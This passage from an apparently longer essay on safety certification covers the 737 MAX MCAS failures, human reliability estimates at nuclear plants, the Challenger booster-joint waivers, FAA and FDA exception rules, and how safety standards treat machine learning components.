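Boeing tested the failure with its pilots in an engineering simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In flight, a false reading from that sensor also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

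This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. The captain eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew flew the rest of the way using the manual trim wheel.

The same airplane took off with another crew on 29 October. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when their corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died.

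In an emergency directive, the FAA then told MAX pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of fault and apparently did use the switches. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

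The three crews responded in three different ways, and none matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are too few to estimate an error rate but enough to rule out a very low one. If crews failed only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of two failures in three flights would be about three in a hundred million.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of regulators from several countries, found that the crews' actions contradicted the third assumption. It also found weaknesses in the checks that should have exposed the problem. The draft crew manual had described MCAS, but the final version did not, so the FAA board that assessed training did not fully know what MCAS did. Boeing did not keep its submitted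 documents up to date with design changes, and the FAA had very few human factors experts on its certification staff.

The assumption about response time was weak too. FAA guidance for test flights allows about one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. GAMA, a manufacturers' association, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) that the regulators' panel found companies seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies to support the figure. An airline pilot expects a normal flight, unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming. In one simulator experiment that Chandra and colleagues describe, 25 light-aircraft pilots faced a runaway trim motor and took about ten seconds on average to act.

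An earlier test had also cast doubt on the fourth assumption, that pilots follow memorised procedures. In 2005, the researcher Au sat 16 qualified Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of the cockpit and described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabiliser. The pilots had trouble identifying the failures and left out steps, added steps or chose the wrong checklist. They were under far less stress than the MAX crews, but they also lacked the cues of a real cockpit.

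The "major" rating also allowed MCAS to act on one sensor at a time, because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. In its review of the redesigned airplane, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail, it would have had to fix the sensor arrangement before the airplane entered service, whatever the exact error rate.

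### Changes in the law and the 2024 circular

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. When a manufacturer significantly changes an existing airliner, the Act requires a safety assessment that uses realistic pilot response times. It also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying experience in operational evaluations. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA has since brought such pilots, from American and foreign airlines, into the evaluations that determine pilot training.

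Since December 2022, the U.S. Code section on *Flight crew alerting* has also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system helps the crew decide what to do first. Applications made before 27 December 2020 are exempt. The Code also contains a broader ban on certifying airliners without assuming realistic crew response times, but this takes effect only after the FAA has issued further regulations.

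In its 2024 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and to account for pilot response time. Manufacturers may rely on crew action to reduce the severity of a failure, but not to replace sound design. These instructions address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but a manufacturer that passes the checks may still treat the crew's success as certain.

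The quality of the checks is therefore decisive, but there was little guidance on how to do them. The NTSB had recommended that the FAA develop standard tools for testing assumptions about pilots, and in 2023 GAMA noted that no official guidance explained how to validate those assumptions. In December 2024, GAMA published its own method for predicting crew errors, and in December 2025 it published one for choosing representative test pilots. Its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists both.

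### Estimating operator error at nuclear plants

Nuclear risk models have to include operators, because many accident sequences depend on whether someone opens a valve or starts a pump. Analysts estimate the probability of error through human reliability analysis. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The analyst divides a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

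THERP also accounts for dependence between errors. Suppose an operator misreads a gauge one time in 100 and a colleague checks the reading. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. But the colleague may trust the first operator or be confused by the same gauge. For what THERP calls high dependence, the analyst raises the second person's error probability from *N* to (1 + *N*)/2, or about 0.5 here. Both are then wrong about one time in 200, so the check only halves the risk. Separately written programs can also fail together, but with THERP the analyst at least puts a number on the dependence.

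SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies each probability by a factor for each of eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, control and display design, fitness for duty, and how the organisation works.

Suppose a reactor has lost the water supply to its steam generators, which normally remove heat from the core. The operators must recognise this and cool the core another way, by pumping water into the reactor and releasing it through relief valves. The analyst rates stress as high, the diagnosis as moderately complex, and everything else as normal.

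| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Moderate complexity | × 2 | × 1 |
| Six other factors, all normal | × 1 | × 1 |
| Result | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The total is 0.042, or about one failure in 24 attempts.

Now suppose that the displays are misleading, which carries a factor of 50 for diagnosis. The factors multiply to 200, and 0.01 × 200 gives an impossible probability of 2. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which *P*₀ is the starting probability and *F* the product of the factors:

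$$P = \frac{P_0 F}{P_0(F-1)+1} = \frac{0.01 \times 200}{0.01 \times 199 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

One judgement about the displays has changed the estimate from one failure in 24 to two in three. This seems realistic, since people do much worse when their instruments mislead them, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether the analyst foresees the problem. The starting figures are also uncertain, because Swain and Guttmann had little data for many tasks and relied on expert judgement.

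### Testing the estimates against real crews

Two large studies compared such estimates with the performance of licensed operators in simulators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, whose results appeared between 2009 and 2014, 14 crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Without knowing the results, 13 teams of analysts used a range of methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at each task.

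In one accident scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crews had to identify and isolate the damaged generator within a time limit. One of the 14 crews missed the limit in the basic version, and seven missed it in a harder version where another failure hid the usual signs of the burst tube.

The crews also had to notice that a relief valve had not fully closed. For seven crews, the indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed, and none of them shut the backup valve within five minutes. The other seven crews saw a correct indication, and all of them succeeded. The operators had similar training and the same task, so the indicator accounted for the difference between an "error rate" of zero and one of 100%.

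The analysts' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a hundred or more. Many teams could broadly separate the hard tasks from the easy ones, but they tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at the hardest. Underestimating these failures is more dangerous than overestimating them, because the hardest tasks contribute most to the risk.

Most methods in the international study had only one team, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the disagreement. The US HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC published in 2016, assigned nine teams to four methods, with at least two teams per method. The teams visited an American plant, interviewed its staff, and predicted how four of its crews would perform in three simulated accidents. Teams that used the same method still produced substantially different estimates. Much of the difference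 arose before the calculation, when the analysts decided what the crew would see, what it would find confusing, and which mistakes were plausible.

Neither study could confirm a low error rate. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. With four crews, it could be as high as 53%. The results can show that an estimated error rate is far too low, but they cannot distinguish one failure in 100 from one in 10,000.

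The FAA therefore has good reason to doubt these numbers, but leaving them out has the same effect as entering an error probability of zero. In the earlier example, the rough SPAR-H figure of 0.042 would give a catastrophe rate of about four in ten million hours, 400 times the limit. An estimate ten times higher or lower would still have shown that the design was unacceptable. The better argument against using estimates is that a manufacturer could adjust them. Under SPAR-H, an analyst who claims the crew has far more time than it needs may divide the probability of a diagnosis error by 100.

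### Limits on credit for operators

Chemical and oil companies reduce this risk by setting claim limits on operators, as British nuclear regulators do for software. Many use layer of protection analysis, in which an engineer lists the independent safeguards against an accident and multiplies their failure probabilities. The method's standard handbook, published by the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 2001, generally assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator's response to an alarm. It sometimes allows 0.01 if the action is simple and the operator has about 40 minutes to act.

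EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems, accepts a claim that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an ordinary alarm with a probability of 0.1. If a company claims a lower figure, the guide expects it to treat and design the alarm as safety equipment. It advises against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any operator action, however simple the action and however many alarms prompt it.

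Suppose a storage tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the company wants to reduce this to once in 10,000 years, a factor of 1,000. An operator who responds to a high-level alarm provides a factor of ten, so other safeguards, such as an automatic valve with its own level sensor, have to provide the remaining factor of 100. If the operator's mistake would start the overflow, the company should not count the same operator's response as an independent safeguard.

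The limit of 0.1 is a convention, and a well-trained operator with a clear alarm probably does better. But it has a similar effect to the ceiling on software, because it stops an optimistic analyst from making the operator the main protection. For MCAS, applying this limit to the crew would have been enough to show that the airplane needed a second safeguard.

### What a licence relies on

A regulator must license anyone who operates a reactor or flies an airliner. The NRC requires reactor operators to pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test that includes a simulator. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years, during which the operator must keep training, take an operating test every year and work enough shifts to stay in practice. American airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flight time, although military service or an aviation degree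 can count towards this, according to *Training Requirements Keep Our Skies Safe*, by the pilots' union ALPA. ALPA's president, Ambrosi, told Congress that first officers also need a qualification for the specific aircraft they fly.

Pilot licensing requirements do not measure a failure rate. By the 3/*p* rule, 1,500 hours without a crash show at 95% confidence only that a pilot crashes less than once per 500 hours on average, and a crash every 500 hours would be a terrible record for an airline. An examiner who passes the pilot must be relying on other knowledge.

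A pilot's examiner relies heavily on knowledge about people in general. People have similar senses, reaction times and limits of attention, and those who do well at one task tend to do well at others. An examiner who watches a candidate handle an engine failure and a difficult landing can therefore reasonably infer a good deal about how the candidate would handle situations the test did not include. Examiners also know how people usually fail. They get tired, forget steps and fix their attention on the wrong instrument, and airlines use duty-hour limits, checklists and two-person crews to guard against these weaknesses.

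Regulators also have a long record of how licensed pilots have performed, and they have changed the training after accidents. New pilots benefit from that record because they resemble earlier ones. Pilots are also accountable, since they can lose their licence and livelihood, and they share the passengers' danger.

These reasons have limits even for people. *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) attributes recent accidents partly to crews who respond poorly when a complex system becomes opaque or ambiguous. The MAX pilots were licensed, but MCAS put them in a situation their training had not covered.

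The reasons for trusting a licensed person are much weaker for a new kind of machine. A person who passes a difficult written examination usually has common sense too, but a machine might pass without the other abilities that examiners take for granted. It may also fail in ways that no human candidate would, which a test designed around human weaknesses could miss. Nobody has decades of experience with similar machines, and the threat of losing a licence will not make a machine careful unless its designers have built in an equivalent. Copies of a program also share every mistake, so their errors may be more closely linked than those of two pilots trained at the same school.

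A program is easier to test than a pilot in one way, because it can be put through 4,600 emergencies and start each one from the same state. The result applies to every identical copy, provided that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the program. An examiner cannot put a pilot through that many emergencies, and the pilot would no longer be surprised after the first.

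## Waivers, exemptions and substitution rules written in advance

Engineers sometimes discover late in a project that their design breaks a safety requirement, or that nobody can produce the evidence it requires. They can then ask for permission to proceed anyway. NASA gave itself this permission for a joint in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, and the joint's failure later destroyed Challenger. Aviation regulators regularly allow departures from their rules, but under stricter procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and wrote a general rule for drugs that nobody can ethically test on sick people.

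### The Space Shuttle's booster joint

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of steel segments that workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, known as a field joint, against the hot gas inside. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring behind it was supposed to hold. NASA's 1977 rules required this kind of backup for most of the Shuttle's systems, so that one failure would not prevent a safe end to the mission.

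In a test that same year, engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of together, which could leave the secondary ring too loose to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported that NASA classified the joint in 1980 as having a backup. In its own list of critical parts, however, NASA stated that nobody could verify this once the pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum. After more tests in 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the secondary ring was unreliable. On 17 December that year, NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew.

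The joint now broke the 1977 rule, so NASA needed a new design or a waiver. Glynn Lunney, the Shuttle program manager, approved the change after a telephone conversation with Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy. The Rogers Commission reported that the board controlling the program's requirements did not meet to discuss it. A headquarters official, Michael Weeks, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

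By approving the waiver, Lunney formally accepted the risk of flying with only one reliable seal, but he thought he was accepting a smaller risk. He told the Commission he had assumed that both seals would work except when small manufacturing variations added up badly. When the chairman asked whether any experience supported this assumption, Lunney said he knew of none that did.

### From the waiver to the accident

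Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring. After gas damaged more rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA treated this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying.

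In January 1985, NASA launched a Shuttle with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Engineers later found soot behind the primary rings of two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the time of NASA's top-level review, an 18-page analysis had been cut to one chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable partly because the joint had a backup, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup two years earlier.

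That April, a primary ring in one of the joints near a booster's nozzle never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring also eroded. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules required managers to solve the problem or find sufficient reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint himself for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. More senior managers apparently did not know that the constraint existed.

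On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second Shuttle, points out that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The booster joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) the next morning, 28 January 1986. One of them leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

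NASA already had data that could have supported the engineers. During the discussion, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. Among all flights, the four at 63°F or below all had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would have damage was less than one in 200.

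### How each exception justified the next

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted a growing risk because they had got away with it before. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying NASA's records, argues instead in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that the managers were mistaken but did not knowingly break the rules. A waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had reviewed the risk and allowed an exception. The flights went ahead under the agency's normal procedures.

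Vaughan found the same sequence after each case of damage. Engineers noticed something unexpected, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recommended flying. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier analyses.

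The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan objects that the managers didn't think they were gambling. That is a good answer to an accusation of recklessness, but the managers' reasoning was still unsound, because a safe return showed only that the damage had not been fatal that time. The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan, but NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the relevant chapter of the board's report, so the board's agreement is not independent support.

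If Vaughan is right, the case is more worrying for anyone who relies on waivers, since people can follow the procedure and still make a disastrous decision. The joint's new classification also did little to make it stand out, because more than 700 other Shuttle parts had the same one.

NASA's managers also believed the Shuttle as a whole was very safe. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that management put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in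 1,000.

The Shuttle's own record could not support management's figure of one in 100,000 either. By the 3/*p* rule, 24 flights without a loss showed with 95% confidence only that the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight was below about one in eight. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

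### Three ways to depart from an aviation rule

The FAA has three formal mechanisms for aircraft that do not fit its rules. Each applies to a particular product, unlike the exceptions in section 25.1309, which apply to every airliner.

| | Special conditions | Equivalent level of safety | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The rules do not adequately cover a novel or unusual feature | The product does not meet the letter of a rule | The applicant asks not to comply with a rule |
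| What the applicant must show | The product meets new requirements written by the FAA | Other factors make up for the departure | The exemption serves the public interest and does not reduce safety |
| Public comment | Yes, through rulemaking | Not required, but the FAA publishes its reasons | Usually, on a summary of the request |
| Example | magniX's electric engines | Cabin pressure systems for airports at 8,000 feet or above | Oxygen masks for airports at 14,000 feet or above |

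The FAA makes all three decisions. Under its *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2010), the local office that worked with the manufacturer wrote up a finding of equivalent safety, but a separate office had to approve it before the aircraft could be certified. The FAA has since retired this edition.

*14 C.F.R. § 21.16* allows special conditions only for novel or unusual features and requires the conditions to match the level of safety in the existing rules. ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, confirms that the FAA must follow public rulemaking procedures when it issues special conditions. The FAA issued them for magniX because the existing rules were written on the assumption that aircraft engines burn fuel. It based the new conditions on an industry standard for electric propulsion and information from the company, according to the FAA explanation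 reproduced by GAMA.

New conditions can still rest on a wrong estimate. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) proposed requirements on five subjects for the Boeing 787, including its electronic flight controls. The FAA wrote separate conditions for the airplane's lithium-ion batteries. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. But in January 2013, batteries failed on two 787s within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the airplane until Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that vented smoke outside.

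A clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows a finding of equivalent safety when other factors compensate for a provision that a product does not meet. For example, the FAA normally requires an aircraft to keep its cabin pressure at least as high as the air pressure at 8,000 feet. At an airport above that altitude, the cabin pressure has to match the thinner air outside before the doors can open. The manufacturer therefore has to show that other measures, such as limiting how long the cabin stays at the lower pressure, keep passengers just as safe.

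An exemption leaves the product out of compliance, temporarily or permanently. The FAA's *Petition For Exemption Guide* tells applicants to show a level of safety at least equal to that of the rule. Oxygen masks, for example, must normally drop before the cabin air gets as thin as it is at 15,000 feet. At an airport just below that altitude, they might drop during an ordinary landing, when passengers are about to breathe the outside air anyway. American road regulators can also grant exemptions, including for driverless vehicles.

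According to AIN, the FAA received so many requests about high-altitude airports that it proposed changing the rules. This handles repeated exceptions better than NASA's approach, because the agency has to justify the new standard openly. The FAA also publishes a *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations*, which shows where manufacturers can base a request on replacement rules that an advisory committee has already drafted.

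The weak point is the word "equivalent", because the FAA often has to judge equivalence without a measurement of how much safety the original rule provides, as with alternatives to the DO-178C methods. Commercial pressure can also affect the process. The National Academies describe manufacturers that promise delivery dates far in advance and start work based on informal decisions about special conditions. By the time the FAA settles the conditions, a stricter requirement may be very expensive to meet.

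### The Animal Rule

The FDA normally requires trials in people to show that a drug works. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, so researchers testing a smallpox drug could not recruit naturally infected patients. They would have to infect volunteers with a disease that killed about three in ten of its victims. The FDA proposed a rule for such cases in 1999 and issued it in 2002, a few months after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists.

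Under this Animal Rule, the FDA may approve a drug on the basis of animal studies if they meet four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or infection causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that scientists understand well enough for this purpose.
- The studies measure a benefit that matters to patients, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
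- Data from animals and people allow the company to choose a dose that should work in people.

The rule covers only serious or life-threatening conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. Companies cannot use it if human trials of effectiveness are ethical and feasible, or if the drug could get approval another way.

The FDA still requires the usual evidence that the drug is safe for people. The company must also plan a study to confirm the benefit in patients, and carry it out if an outbreak or attack makes that feasible and ethical. Patients must be told that the approval relied on animal studies. The FDA can restrict who supplies the drug, and can withdraw approval if the study finds no benefit or the company fails to pursue it diligently.

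In 2018, the FDA used the rule to approve tecovirimat for smallpox. Researchers had tested it on monkeys infected with the mpox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox. Most treated animals survived, while nearly all the untreated ones died. The safety evidence included data from 359 healthy volunteers. By the 3/*p* rule, a side effect that appeared in none of them could still affect up to one person in 120. That risk may be acceptable in a smallpox epidemic but would be worrying in a drug for a mild disease.

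The main scientific objection is that a drug may work in animals but not in people. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and many fail because they do not work as well in patients as they did in animals. Requiring a second species helps only if it does not differ from humans in the same relevant ways as the first. Researchers testing tecovirimat also had to use related viruses, because smallpox naturally infects only humans.

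Outbreaks of mpox later allowed researchers to test tecovirimat on patients. In a trial of 597 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose first results came out in 2024, the drug did not heal sores faster than a placebo. It did not speed healing in a second, international trial either. These results cast doubt on the animal evidence, because the monkeys had also been infected with the mpox virus.

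The Congolese trial does not show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. The monkeys had received a dose of virus that was almost always fatal, whereas fewer than 2% of the Congolese patients died, so the trial provided little evidence about whether the drug prevents deaths. Many patients had also been ill for days before treatment began. In one monkey study, five of six animals survived when treatment started four days after infection, but only three of six survived when it started after six days. The trials give good reason to be less confident in tecovirimat, though a government facing smallpox would probably still want it.

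### What makes a departure disciplined

Regulators should set the conditions before they know which result they need. Feynman describes how NASA changed its criteria for the turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to approve. NASA later approved blades for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks after that time. NASA came to count only a complete fracture as a failure, whereas the FAA would have counted a crack. By NASA's new definition, no engine had failed. The Animal Rule makes such a change harder, because the FDA published the rule's four conditions years before it considered tecovirimat.

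The person who grants the exception should not be responsible for keeping the project on schedule. Mulloy managed the boosters, imposed the launch constraint and then waived it. The Columbia board found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the program they were supposed to supervise. Spaceflight Now reported that the board wanted an independent technical authority to control the Shuttle's requirements and any waivers of them. But independence is of little use if the people deciding lack information. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition.

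A departure also needs measures that make up for the missing protection, and somebody has to check that those measures work. NASA tested the seals before each launch by forcing air into the joints, and it raised the test pressure in stages to make sure the rings were sealing. But the air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage or leaks rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew the test could cause holes but considered it necessary. The FAA's procedures for equivalent safety are better in this respect, because the agency must record which compensating features the operator has to maintain for as long as the aircraft flies.

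An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a waiver. The 1983 waiver covered 20 launches over almost three years, including Challenger's last. But an expiry date is not enough if renewal is automatic. The launch constraint came up before every flight, and Mulloy waived it each time by comparing the latest damage with damage NASA had already accepted. He should have compared it with the original design, which allowed no damage. Five days before the accident, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. Thiokol had requested the closure while it was still looking for a solution, and when the Commission asked one of Thiokol's engineers why, he said he did it because he was asked to.

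Finally, someone must have a duty to collect the missing evidence, and they should lose something if they delay. In April 1984, NASA ordered a review of the booster joints. Thiokol sent a plan within weeks but took until August 1985 to deliver its full response. The two organisations also disagreed about how far the joints opened under pressure, and did not finish the test meant to settle the question until after the accident. NASA kept launching throughout, so Thiokol lost little by being slow. The FDA can at least withdraw a drug if the company neglects its follow-up study, but for smallpox nobody can begin that study until the disease returns.

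## Machine learning under safety standards: from exclusion to conditional use

After years of discouraging machine learning for safety, standards bodies are now trying to set conditions for its use in advance, as the FDA did with the Animal Rule. In machine learning, developers build a model with adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than writing the rules it follows. A training procedure changes the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Many of these models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple arithmetic.

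### The entry in IEC 61508

The software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 have one row on AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", in the software architecture table. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, the table makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and labels the technique "not recommended" at every higher level.

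Read literally, the entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults, for example by working out that a sensor has drifted and replacing its reading with an estimate. It does not mention networks that recognise people or steer vehicles. IEC even describes the technique favourably in Part 7, suggesting that AI could support supervisory actions very efficiently in diverse channels. It also assumes that developers can derive the system's rules from the specification, which fits the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s better than a trained network.

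Engineers usually read the entry more broadly. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text for Norwegian engineering students, states that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. The European railway software standard has a row for AI and machine learning in general. *AI in Railway Software*, by the software company Critical Software, describes that row as a prohibition at any SIL.

Neither entry is strictly a ban. The railway standard, CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), defines five labels, from "mandatory" to "not recommended", and none forbids a technique. A developer who uses a "not recommended" technique must record why in the software quality assurance plan. Under IEC 61508, the developer must likewise explain the choice in writing and get the assessor's agreement.

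The burden of proof differs, however. If a railway developer uses an approved combination of techniques, the assessor must accept it and may check only that the developer applied it correctly. If the developer justifies a different combination, the assessor "may" accept it. A company could therefore spend years developing a neural network without knowing whether the assessor will approve it. The justification is also hard to write. Lundteigen lists four properties from IEC 61508 that are difficult to show for AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour.

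In practice, the label therefore works much like an exclusion, although a developer with a strong argument could still win approval from a willing assessor. Some other standards explicitly forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report India adopted verbatim as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Why the usual evidence fails

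Suppose a driverless truck carries pallets around a factory and uses a neural network to detect people in its camera images. With ordinary software, developers would trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Here, the requirement is to detect everyone in the truck's path, but nobody can write down everything a person might look like, including someone in a wheelchair or carrying a large box. The training images replace the detailed specification, and no particular weight in the network corresponds to "wheelchair".

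Code review fails for a related reason. The network might have ten million weights but need only 500 lines of code to multiply and add them. Reviewers can and should check those lines thoroughly, but the same code could run a network that recognises cats. The behaviour that matters depends on the weights, which nobody can read as they would a program.

Measures of test coverage are almost meaningless for machine learning. A single photograph may exercise every line of an image-recognition model's code and both outcomes of every decision, so testers would reach full coverage after one test. Coverage is useful for ordinary software because the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem, so a missing test for one branch often points to a situation that nobody has considered. As ISO and IEC note in TR 5469, most software that learns from data lacks this correspondence.

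Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open, sticking closed or leaking, and add a protection against each. This is hard to do for a neural network, which can give any wrong answer for any image, sometimes because of changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Fixing one failure can also cause another. If developers add pictures of wheelchairs to the training data, the retrained network may become worse at recognising people who are crouching, so they have to test everything again. ISO and IEC suggest applying the failure analysis to the training process instead, for example by asking how a mislabelled set of images could get into the training data.

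Mathematical proof has had some success with small networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University examined 45 networks, each with 300 units, that other researchers had built for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that the networks gave the intended advice in several kinds of encounter, and found a case in which one did not. But these networks were trained to reproduce an existing table of advice, which gave the proofs an exact reference, and the factory network has nothing comparable.

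Statistical testing still works. If each image is an independent trial and the network detects the person in all 3,000 test images, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000. The usual conditions are hard to meet, because somebody must label every image correctly, and the result may no longer hold if the factory changes its lighting or its workers' uniforms. Under TR 5469, the test data need only be "sufficiently similar" to the data in use, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood insisted on an identical distribution.

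When the required evidence cannot be produced for ordinary software, certifiers can rely instead on evidence of careful development. Much of this substitute evidence is also missing for a trained network, which makes measurement more important.

### Conditional use under TR 5469

TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024, sorts each case by the role AI plays and by how far existing methods apply to it, rather than treating AI as a single technique. The table shows the roles, with examples from the factory truck.

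| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to stop the truck |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the stopping program |
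| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that plans routes, and so changes how often the truck has to brake |
| D | Isolated from the safety function | A network on a separate computer that counts pallets |

The other part of the scheme has three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components of different classes. The library that multiplies the weights of the truck's neural network can be class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

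At levels A1 to C, a class II component needs additional requirements and a class III component has no recognised route to acceptance. At level D, the class does not matter. A model may keep learning after installation only at level D, because a network's test results are weak evidence of its behaviour once its weights have changed.

The scheme therefore keeps an exclusion for class III but makes it depend on the use. This is more sensible than one label for all AI, since a tool that suggests test cases is less dangerous than a network that controls the brakes. The line between classes II and III is the weak point because ISO and IEC give no numerical test for it, so two assessors could place the same network in different classes. The scheme also does not specify which SIL a class II component can support.

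For class II, much of the additional evidence concerns data. Developers first list the dangerous situations and check that the test data contain each one. They then check that the data cover the reasonable variations of each situation, that there are enough varied examples, and that the network's outputs stay the same when an image changes slightly. For the truck, one situation might be a person stepping out from behind a shelf, with variations such as dark clothing, a crouching person and a wet floor that reflects the lights.

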